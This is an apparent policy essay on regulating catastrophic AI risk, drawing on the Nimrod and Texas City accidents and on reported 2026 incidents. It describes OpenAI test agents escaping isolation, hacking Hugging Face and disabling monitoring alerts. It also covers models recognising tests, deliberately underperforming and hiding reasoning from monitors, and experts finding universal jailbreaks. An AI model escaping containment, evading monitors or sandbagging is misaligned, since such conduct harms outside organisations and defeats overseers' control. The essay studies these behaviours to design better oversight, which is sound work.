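Cosmetic compliance doesn't require bad intentions. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $9 million a year and halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the safeguard saves society an average of $500 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $10 billion, the safeguard saves its owners an average of only $5 million a year, less than it costs. Now suppose that spending $1 million on a better safety case makes regulators 10 percentage points more likely to approve a model that would earn $200 million, which raises the developer's expected earnings by $20 million. A developer that considers only its own finances will pay for the safety case and skip the safeguard.

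A regulator enforcing a pollution limit can catch a factory that skips the filter because its readings are worse. When nobody can see the result, a careless developer can hire the same writers as a careful one to prepare its safety documents. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones pass a review of their documents. An official who learns that a developer has passed should raise their estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to only about 51%. The review is useful only if careless developers are much less likely to pass.

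A developer can even be worse off for being candid. If it looks hard for problems and reports five unsolved ones, it gives a regulator five reasons to object, while a rival that didn't look has none to report. OpenAI's precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex similarly exposed the company to an accusation.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in mid-air. It exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during the refueling and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

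Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer whom the government asked to investigate, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done most of the work on the safety case. A team at the ministry managed the project and accepted the result, and the defense company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. On paper, this arrangement had the parts that reformers now want for AI: a developer that makes the case, a customer that can reject it and an outsider that checks it.

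Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed. That flight record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Nimrod had gained its mid-air refueling equipment only in the 1980s, well after it entered service. Several engineering decisions, made years apart, had put fuel close to a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed this danger and prevented the accident.

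Each check failed in a different way. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and at a 2004 meeting it deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The ministry's team gave the project to a fairly junior person with too little supervision, signed off on the work, and then handled the remaining hazards badly itself. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. The gaps were in the reports, so any skeptical reader could have objected without knowing the probability of a fire.

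Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage this failure, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them shorter, and have the people who operate the aircraft help write them. He also recommended an independent military aviation regulator, which the government set up in 2010. His criticisms are therefore about how safety cases are carried out, though they also show that having one guarantees little.

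### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

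Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI's testing did not match what it told the public. According to the state, OpenAI had given assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from causing damage outside. The state alleges that OpenAI instead removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and broke its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

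In a report of August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI has not conceded that its earlier statements were misleading or that it broke the law.

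The state also disputes how much OpenAI has disclosed since then. According to Xinhua, which cites the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are OpenAI's own count, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the two totals may rest on different definitions. But if OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents it counted, its disclosures were a poor guide to how often its controls failed. Both figures came from OpenAI, so the state has no independent total to check them against.

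OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his statement that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also denies stonewalling the investigation. According to Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state responds that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

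According to NPR, Meta and Anthropic have both found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, though a common failure could still be foreseeable.

No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Even if they are all true, OpenAI may have known that its monitoring fell short of its assurances, which would make the assurances cosmetic in Krawiec's sense. Or it may have had real safeguards that it sincerely overestimated, as the Nimrod team overestimated the safety of its aircraft. Records of who knew what, and when, would help distinguish these possibilities. Either way, an outsider could not have learned from the assurances whether the monitoring worked.

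An assurance can also go out of date. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and California's complaint against the company mentions this, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer could truthfully describe its monitoring in a framework in March, and its agents could disable that monitoring in April.

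### Does the complaint use SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community or a considerable number of people. It does not cite SB 53. Press accounts of the lawsuit describe the same two claims. SB 53 could still come in indirectly, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

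The state has reasons to prefer the older laws. The attack on Hugging Face was not a reportable incident under SB 53, which also has a good-faith exemption for false statements. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. That law also lets a court order a company to change its practices and pay back money it gained from them.

Its penalties are smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI companies named, the total would be at most $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading communication instead. California won about $300 million from Johnson & Johnson that way, over the company's marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

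The deception claim avoids the problem of measuring catastrophic risk, as would a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The nuisance claim still partly faces it because, according to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge would need some view of how likely and how serious further attacks are, although the judge could reason from real incidents.

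In 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general pressed OpenAI over the safety of children who use ChatGPT. Bonta said then that his office was interested in the outcome and that "We leave it to them for the how" (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, 2025). The new lawsuit is mainly about the "how", which makes sense if the outcome he fears most, such as an attack on a power grid, hasn't happened yet.

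Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's records. That account could show whether OpenAI's assurances matched its practice. Myrow adds that getting it depends on the case not settling before trial.

### When planning rules reduced harm

The best-known evidence that process duties can work comes from American pollution laws. Around 1990, fourteen states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals, look for ways to reduce it and write a plan. The factories generally did not have to carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear, an environmental economist at Duke University, compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30% more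 than the others did, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

That is a large effect for a duty to write a plan. Managers who had to examine their waste probably found cheap savings they had overlooked and then exhausted them. Reducing catastrophic risk offers fewer such savings, since a developer that lowers the chance of an epidemic doesn't see its bills fall.

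The factories also reported their own releases. A factory that used less than a certain amount of a chemical didn't have to report it, so a small cut in use could make its entire release disappear from the data. Bennear calculated in a 2008 article that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Even when a result can be measured, some of the reported improvement can be false.

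A study of California workplaces more directly separates having a safety document from acting on it. Since 1991, the state has required employers to have a written program for preventing injuries and to follow it by finding and fixing hazards, investigating accidents and training workers. John Mendeloff and colleagues at the research institute RAND evaluated the rule in 2012. About 80% of the citations inspectors issued under it were for not having the written program, and these had no detectable effect on injuries. When inspectors cited an employer for failing at one of the specific tasks, its injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Some of those employers may have improved anyway after a bad year, but the difference between the two kinds of citation is still hard to explain if the document was what mattered.

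A 1996 US rule required each meat plant to identify the points where contamination could happen, set limits for them and keep records. Government inspectors also tested the meat for salmonella. About 20% of chicken carcasses tested positive before the rule, and roughly 11% did in the first years after it. In a 2001 case about ground beef, a federal appeals court decided that the government could not shut down a plant just for failing salmonella tests. The chicken figure then rose to about 16% by 2005. In 2006 the government began ranking plants by their results and planning to publish the names of poor performers, and by 2009 the figure was about 7%.

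The written plans were compulsory throughout this period, but the consequences of failing a test changed. This suggests the plans worked best when failing a test had consequences, but doesn't prove it, because inspectors did not choose their samples to measure national trends and there was no comparison group.

Voluntary programs have done worse. The American chemical industry started Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, and its members promised to follow codes of good management. In the early years, nobody outside the industry checked whether they did, and the industry association did not punish those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later estimated that members' factories released about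 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar factories owned by nonmembers.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American factories that had promised the government to police themselves. Factories under heavy inspection were more likely to keep the promise, and those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to. A regulator that inspects a firm less because it has promised to behave may therefore remove the firm's reason for keeping the promise.

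### What the successful cases had in common

In the cases that worked, people could frequently see something other than the plan, such as a published release figure, an unrepaired machine or a bacterial test, so a plant that neglected its plan would probably be found out within months. Responsible Care shows that this isn't enough, because its members' releases appeared in the same public inventory as everyone else's, but nothing happened to a member that performed badly.

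A regulator can't measure the chance of an AI catastrophe frequently, but it can test particular safeguards that often. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will detect, within an hour, any agent that leaves a test environment. An inspector could stage ten harmless escapes over a year without warning. If the staff caught all ten, the inspector could say with 95% confidence only that they would miss fewer than about 26% of such escapes. That is a weak guarantee, but a company that overlooked signs of escaped agents for weeks would almost certainly fail the test, and there would be no argument about the wording of its framework.

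Staged escapes would have to include attempts to switch off the alarms, since real agents have done that. The inspector would also have to keep changing the staged escapes, or the developer would learn to catch only those.

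## Can proxies and early warning signs stand in for the catastrophe?

A staged escape tests a safeguard, but its result is at best a proxy outcome and provides little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. A law could set its limit on the proxy, for example by requiring staff to catch nine out of ten staged escapes, and an inspector could check that. Whether such a limit protects anyone depends on how well the proxy tracks the risk of catastrophe.

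A good proxy must have a causal link to the catastrophe, so that the risk falls when the proxy improves. Someone other than the developer must be able to measure it, and it must be hard to improve without reducing the risk.

Speed is a fairly good proxy for danger on a road. Faster cars kill more people, and the police can measure speed with a radar gun. But drivers can brake for a fixed camera and accelerate after passing it, so the camera's readings can improve more than the road's safety does.

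### The wrong proxy at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the refinery's injury rate, the safety measure BP was watching, was a third of the industry average and had improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people died at the site in 2004, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths.

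The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicle accidents and similar mishaps, while explosions come from causes such as corroded pipes, overfilled vessels and broken alarms. Better handrails prevent falls but not explosions, so the injury rate, though easy to count, had little causal link to explosions. Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, notes that nobody would judge an airline's flight safety by how often its staff get hurt at work.

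BP's own records contained a better proxy, the number of leaks and spills at Texas City, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A leak of flammable material is a step toward an explosion, and a 52% rise in numbers this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody's bonus depended on leaks. For ordinary workers, half of the bonus depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured by injuries.

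Hopkins therefore recommends counting the harm itself if it happens often enough to give a meaningful rate, and otherwise counting the closest event before it in the causal chain that does. A government can judge a country's coal mines by their deaths, but a single refinery may go years without a death, so it has to count leaks. AI catastrophe has no meaningful rate even worldwide, so a regulator has to move far back along the chain, and the causal link becomes less certain with each step.

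### Indicators in tiers

After the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the steelworkers' union to write a common standard for safety indicators. The resulting standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, was first published in 2010 and sorts indicators into four tiers. Tier 1 counts the most serious releases of material and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief valve having to open, and Tier 4 covers operating discipline, such as overdue inspections. API considers the top two tiers suitable for public reporting and intends the other two for use inside each plant.

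*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, pairs a leading indicator with a lagging one for each important safeguard. For an alarm that stops a tank from overfilling, the leading indicator might be the share of alarm tests that staff complete on time, and the lagging indicator might be the number of times the tank went above its safe level. If staff complete every test on time and the tank still overfills, the company learns that the tests are checking the wrong thing.

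The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the first edition of the American standard was useful but seriously flawed. According to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, events in the top two tiers are probably too rare to be a basis for judging a single site, or even most companies. The lower tiers have no common definitions, so nobody can use them to compare sites. The steelworkers' union had left the drafting committee in 2009 because it thought industry had too many of the votes. The board concluded that regulators might need a role in choosing indicators.

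When serious releases are rare, a year without one is only weak evidence that a refinery is well run. Suppose a well-run refinery averages one serious release a year and a badly run one averages two. The well-run refinery has a 37% chance of a year without any, and the badly run one has a 14% chance. An AI regulator would face the same choice between tracking rare events that are strong evidence about catastrophic risk and more frequent events that are weaker evidence.

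### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The NRC learns more from near misses by scoring each one on how likely it was to lead to severe core damage. It set up the program in 1979, in response to the Lewis group's review of the Reactor Safety Study. These near misses, called precursors, are events that would have led to severe core damage if other things had also gone wrong. NRC staff match the failures that occurred with accident sequences in a risk model and calculate the probability that the rest of a sequence would have followed.

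Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and operators then had a 1 in 50 chance of not restoring power in time, the event scores 1 in 1,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000.

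Most reported events at nuclear plants turn out not to matter. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024, of which staff screened out 141 and analyzed 24. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold and 26 exceeded 1 in 1,000. An NRC annual report dates the last significant precursor to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

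Precursor scores pass the three tests fairly well. The risk model links precursors causally to accidents. Plants have to report events, and the NRC's own inspectors supply further evidence. The main way for a plant to reduce its precursors is to have fewer failures. But the scores are only as good as the risk model, including how it treats failures that share a cause. The program is also mainly meant to track the risk from all operating plants together, not from each one, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC (1999) used the scores to judge its own performance too, with a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year.

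Nobody can score an AI agent's escape in this way, because no risk model gives the probability that an escaped agent will cause a catastrophe. A regulator could still rank escapes by how many safeguards were left. An agent that a monitor stops at the edge of the test environment is less worrying than one that reaches another company's servers and goes unnoticed for days. The ranking needs no probabilities, but it can mislead if a single flaw could disable all the remaining safeguards.

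### Dangerous-capability results

Capability thresholds use test results as a proxy for risk. Kasirzadeh compares Anthropic's first safety framework to the statistical models that estimate a prisoner's chance of reoffending from their criminal history. In both cases, assessors infer the risk from what they can observe, because they cannot observe it directly. She says such a model needs validity, meaning that its levels track the real risk, and reliability, meaning that different assessors reach the same level.

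For misuse, a low score on a capability test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't help a beginner make a virus won't cause an epidemic by that route, so a low score rules the route out if the score is accurate. A high score shows only that such an epidemic is possible. Scores are a weaker guide to loss of control, because experts don't agree on which abilities would be enough to cause it.

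Outsiders can run the tests if the developer gives them full access. But a developer can lower the score without making the model safer, by giving it too little time or too few tools, or by training it to refuse the test questions. Anyone who gets around those refusals can still use the model's full ability. The model may also recognize the test and deliberately perform below its ability.

Some familiar problems with AI tests are less harmful when the test measures dangerous abilities. If test questions leak into a model's training data, its score usually goes up, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the error is on the safe side. The shortcuts that Stanovsky and colleagues describe have the same effect, because a model can pick up on patterns in the questions and answer correctly without being able to do the task. On a test that counts refusals, these problems make a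 model look safer than it is. For example, a model that has seen the questions may refuse exactly those and answer others like them.

### Hours needed to defeat a model's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of dangerous requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took minutes on the earlier model and several hours on the later one, about a fortyfold increase. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

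The hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model are directly linked to misuse, as in Clymer and colleagues' formula. They are irrelevant if the model is stolen or anyone can download its weights, because whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards. They are also of little use to a regulator judging whether a model might escape its developer's control. Even for misuse, the work may only need to be done once, because an expert who finds a jailbreak can publish it.

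An outsider can take the measurement, but the result varies a lot. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of trying, and succeeds after seven hours. The 95% confidence interval for the average time such experts would need runs from about 2 hours to about 280. Showing that a model meets a legal minimum of, say, 20 hours would therefore require many separate attempts by several teams.

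The time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards is harder to manipulate than a capability score, because the most obvious way to increase it is to build better safeguards. But a developer that knows the testing team's usual methods could block only those, so the team has to keep changing them.

### Unauthorized actions and reported incidents

The closest AI equivalent of a refinery leak is an agent acting without permission, such as by leaving its test environment or using a password it found. Such actions are closely linked to loss of control, because a catastrophe of that kind would have to include them.

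A count of unauthorized actions means little without knowing how much work the agents did. Eighty in a million hours of work would be much worse than 80 in a hundred million, so the American refinery standard likewise divides releases by hours worked, including contractors' hours. The events also need a careful definition, and nobody has written a list of what to count for AI agents. Hopkins gives such a list for what the Baker panel would have had BP count as a fire. It includes soot inside a tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch but not a fire in an office trash can.

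Counting blocked attempts would also make sense. The Chemical Safety Board criticized the refinery standard for leaving out releases that stayed small because the controls worked. If a monitor stops an agent from copying itself to an outside server, no harm results, but a regulator would want to know how often the agent tries.

In tests, an outsider can run the same scenario on a model hundreds of times and publish the rate. In everyday use, only the developer and its customers have the records, and a developer that watches its agents less closely will find fewer unauthorized actions. A limit on the count would therefore favor the companies that monitor least. Staging escapes to see how many the staff catch can partly correct for this. If staff catch 5 of 10 staged escapes and report 40 real ones, the true number is probably closer to 80, assuming real escapes are about as hard to notice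 as staged ones.

Reported incidents have the strongest causal link because they include real harm, but there are few of them, and the developer usually decides what to report. Narrow legal definitions also keep the number low. California's SB 53 covers roughly what refineries call Tier 1 events and nothing below them. Until the state publishes its first summary, nobody outside government can use the reports as an indicator. By contrast, the NRC received 165 reports from 94 reactors in 2024, and its own staff, not the plants, decided that most of them were unimportant.

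| Proxy | Causal link to a catastrophe | Can an outsider measure it? | Hard to improve without reducing the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate at a refinery | Weak | Yes | No, safer walkways improve it |
| Nuclear precursor scores | Strong, if the risk model is right | Yes | Mostly |
| Dangerous-capability results | Good for misuse, looser for loss of control | Yes, with full access | No, weak testing improves them |
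| Expert hours to defeat safeguards | Good for misuse, unless someone has the model's weights | Yes, with several skilled teams | Mostly, if the teams change their methods |
| Rate of unauthorized actions | Good for loss of control | In tests, but not in everyday use | No, less monitoring improves it |
| Reported incidents | Strongest, but incidents are rare | Only if someone else notices them | No, silence improves them |

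### What 80 losses of control can show

None of the more than 80 losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI's testing was a catastrophe, though the attack on Hugging Face was serious. They could be mistaken for 80 trials that all ended well.

By the rule of three, 80 trials without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe per loss of control is below about 4%. That bound is far too weak for certification, because a company that lost control 80 times a year with a 4% risk each time would cause about three catastrophes a year on average.

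If the law's limit is instead 1 in 10,000 per year and there are 80 losses of control a year, each one may carry at most a 1 in 800,000 chance of catastrophe. Showing that from the record would take 2.4 million losses of control without a catastrophe, or 30,000 years at that rate. Showing compliance from years of deployment without a catastrophe would take just as long. Counting near misses doesn't shorten the wait, because the count gives no information about how likely a near miss is to become a catastrophe.

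Even the 4% bound depends on the 80 events being alike and independent, and they probably weren't. If they came from only ten underlying faults, each of which let agents out several times, there were ten independent trials and the bound is about 26%. The events may also differ in kind. An agent briefly loading a forbidden web page is no evidence about what would happen if a more capable one reached a power company's network.

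Splitting the path into steps may improve the estimate only slightly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of the 80 escaped agents reached the internet, 4 of those 20 broke into another organization, and none of the 4 did lasting damage. The first two steps are well measured, at about 25% and 20%. But four cases without lasting damage show only that the chance of the last step is below about 53%. Multiplying the three figures gives an upper figure of about 2.6%, not much better than 4%. More data on the first two steps would hardly lower it.

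The 80 events are much more useful as evidence about containment. If companies had a duty to keep agents inside the test environment, breaches could be counted, and a company with 80 of them could not claim to have complied, whatever the probability of catastrophe. The count can also show change. If it fell to 40 the next year, with the same definitions, monitoring and amount of testing, the drop would be larger than chance would normally produce.

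### When the proxy becomes the target

Once a law sets a limit on a proxy, developers have a reason to improve the proxy instead of the safety it stands for. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco made this their main objection to oversight through tests in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026). They trace the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start working to score well on the measure. Their example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and made the car run cleaner until the test was over. The Environmental Protection Agency's detailed test protocol for engines did not prevent this.

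Gasser and colleagues think the problem is worse with AI, because a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. They say test results feed directly into what the model learns to optimize. This is true of tests that developers use during training, but not of tests that a regulator keeps private. It is harder to prevent a model from learning what tests look like in general and behaving better whenever it sees one.

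The most obvious response is to keep the test secret, but that raises a fairness problem, since developers should be able to find out what the law requires of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that publishing the questions ruins a test, while publishing how experts write, choose and score them makes it more trustworthy. A regulator could therefore announce that its limit is 50% on a test of a stated ability, explain the scoring, and let an independent body check the questions in private.

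Even secret questions become less useful as models improve. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems. If every leading model scores above 95%, a regulator knows that all of them have passed a 50% threshold but can no longer tell which is the most dangerous. This can happen quickly, as when models reached superhuman scores on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of questions that its managers keep replacing. The cost rises as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. They expect private test makers to spend too little on this because most of the benefit goes to others, so they want public funding.

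A regulator can also run the tests itself, without warning, and the EU's power to make a developer switch off logging would help here. But a model that recognizes tests would still recognize these. A possible remedy is to measure what models do in real use, or at least on copies of real tasks, much as researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. According to Gasser and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that monitoring after release is still much less developed than testing before it.

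Gasser and colleagues want several evaluators with different incentives and regular independent reviews of the measures, and they want tests to expire unless someone shows that they still work. They compare the situation to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched with a misshapen mirror because the instrument used to check it was faulty and nobody had made an effective second check. Several evaluators would guard against that kind of error. The reviews are harder for catastrophic risk because one warning sign that Gasser and colleagues suggest is a gap between test scores and real-world outcomes, and without catastrophes there are no outcomes to compare. A reviewer could instead compare scores with smaller harms, for example by checking whether models that score low on hacking tests are used in real break-ins.

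They would also rather specify how an organization makes decisions, who takes part and what counts as evidence than set a number in advance. That avoids the problem of targets but brings back the one Krawiec and Edelman found, that a company can follow a procedure for show.

The choice of proxy matters as much as how officials protect it. Hopkins warns that once an indicator has consequences, people start to manage the indicator, and that this is easiest when it counts activities. A manager who has to train more people can shorten the course without guilt, but understating the number of equipment failures takes some dishonesty. Similarly, an AI company required to hold a certain number of red-team exercises can shorten them, while one required to report every unauthorized action can evade the duty mainly by not looking or by lying. Staged escapes can expose a company that isn't looking, and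 a ban on false statements like the one in SB 53 lets a state sue a company that lies.

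## Can outside assessors check what a developer asserts?

Someone other than the developer must measure most of these proxies. Outside assessors could also examine the developer's whole claim that its risk is acceptable. If they could settle whether that claim is true, step 3 of the critics' argument would fail, because the developer's figure would no longer be the only one. In 2025 and 2026, assessors corrected factual errors and exposed weak arguments in safety reports. But they depended on the developers for access, and the developers could often edit or block the assessors' published findings.

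### Procedure, tests and conclusions

People use "audit" and "evaluation" for three different jobs. An assessor can check whether the developer followed its own procedure, repeat the developer's tests, or judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence.

The developer in the earlier example declares the risk acceptable because its model scores 42% on hacking tasks, below its own threshold of 50%. An assessor checking procedure would look for records showing that staff ran the tests as promised. An assessor repeating the tests might get 43%. The developer would pass both checks even if a model that completes 42% of the tasks can already help criminals shut down a hospital.

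Of an assessor's three jobs, only judging the developer's conclusion bears on the outcome. That job still relies on checking procedures and test results, because a good argument doesn't support its conclusion if it starts from a wrong test score. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check procedure.

Repeating tests also gives an assessor limited evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had ten business days to run its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026, and used five tasks. METR (2026) warned that it did not intend to verify compliance with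 any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are some of the best-documented attempts to judge a developer's conclusion. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic staff and answers to a checklist of assumptions. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic let METR approach staff who hadn't seen the answers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published.

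The checklist still exposed an error. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that text, misleading anyone who monitors it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. It also suggested ways to reduce the pressure on future models.

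Anthropic found another error by preparing to share its records. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the company's search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no others as serious.

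METR's most serious objection was to a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same if all 16 had put the chance at 45% or at 0.1%.

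Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic questioned them again and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never said so directly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science in months of public use. It had reasoned similarly in March in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the same model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but said METR would have been less confident without weeks of public use without a major incident. A few weeks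 without a major incident are almost no evidence about a rare catastrophe, though they are better evidence that a model lacks an ability that many users would have noticed.

Anthropic made the important claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. In its March review, METR rated its agreement with this claim "Uncertain". It was concerned throughout the review that the model might recognize when someone was testing it.

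Anthropic revised that report in response, and in an updated review METR (2026) dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Most of these concerned how Anthropic had argued, and a better-argued report doesn't make a model safer. METR also advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all use of its programming tool, Claude Code, instead of the 10% it was monitoring, which would do more for safety than any change to the text.

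In these three reviews, METR found no issue it considered serious enough to reject Anthropic's main conclusion. The conclusions may all have been right, or METR may have been lenient. Agreement alone would not distinguish between these possibilities, even across thirty reviews.

### When the assessor's evidence is secret

The terms of access have varied a lot. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

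Two weeks later METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, having seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her as saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have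 been crossed already. Disagreements like this are valuable because they concern what the evidence means, and neither checking procedures nor repeating tests would have revealed them.

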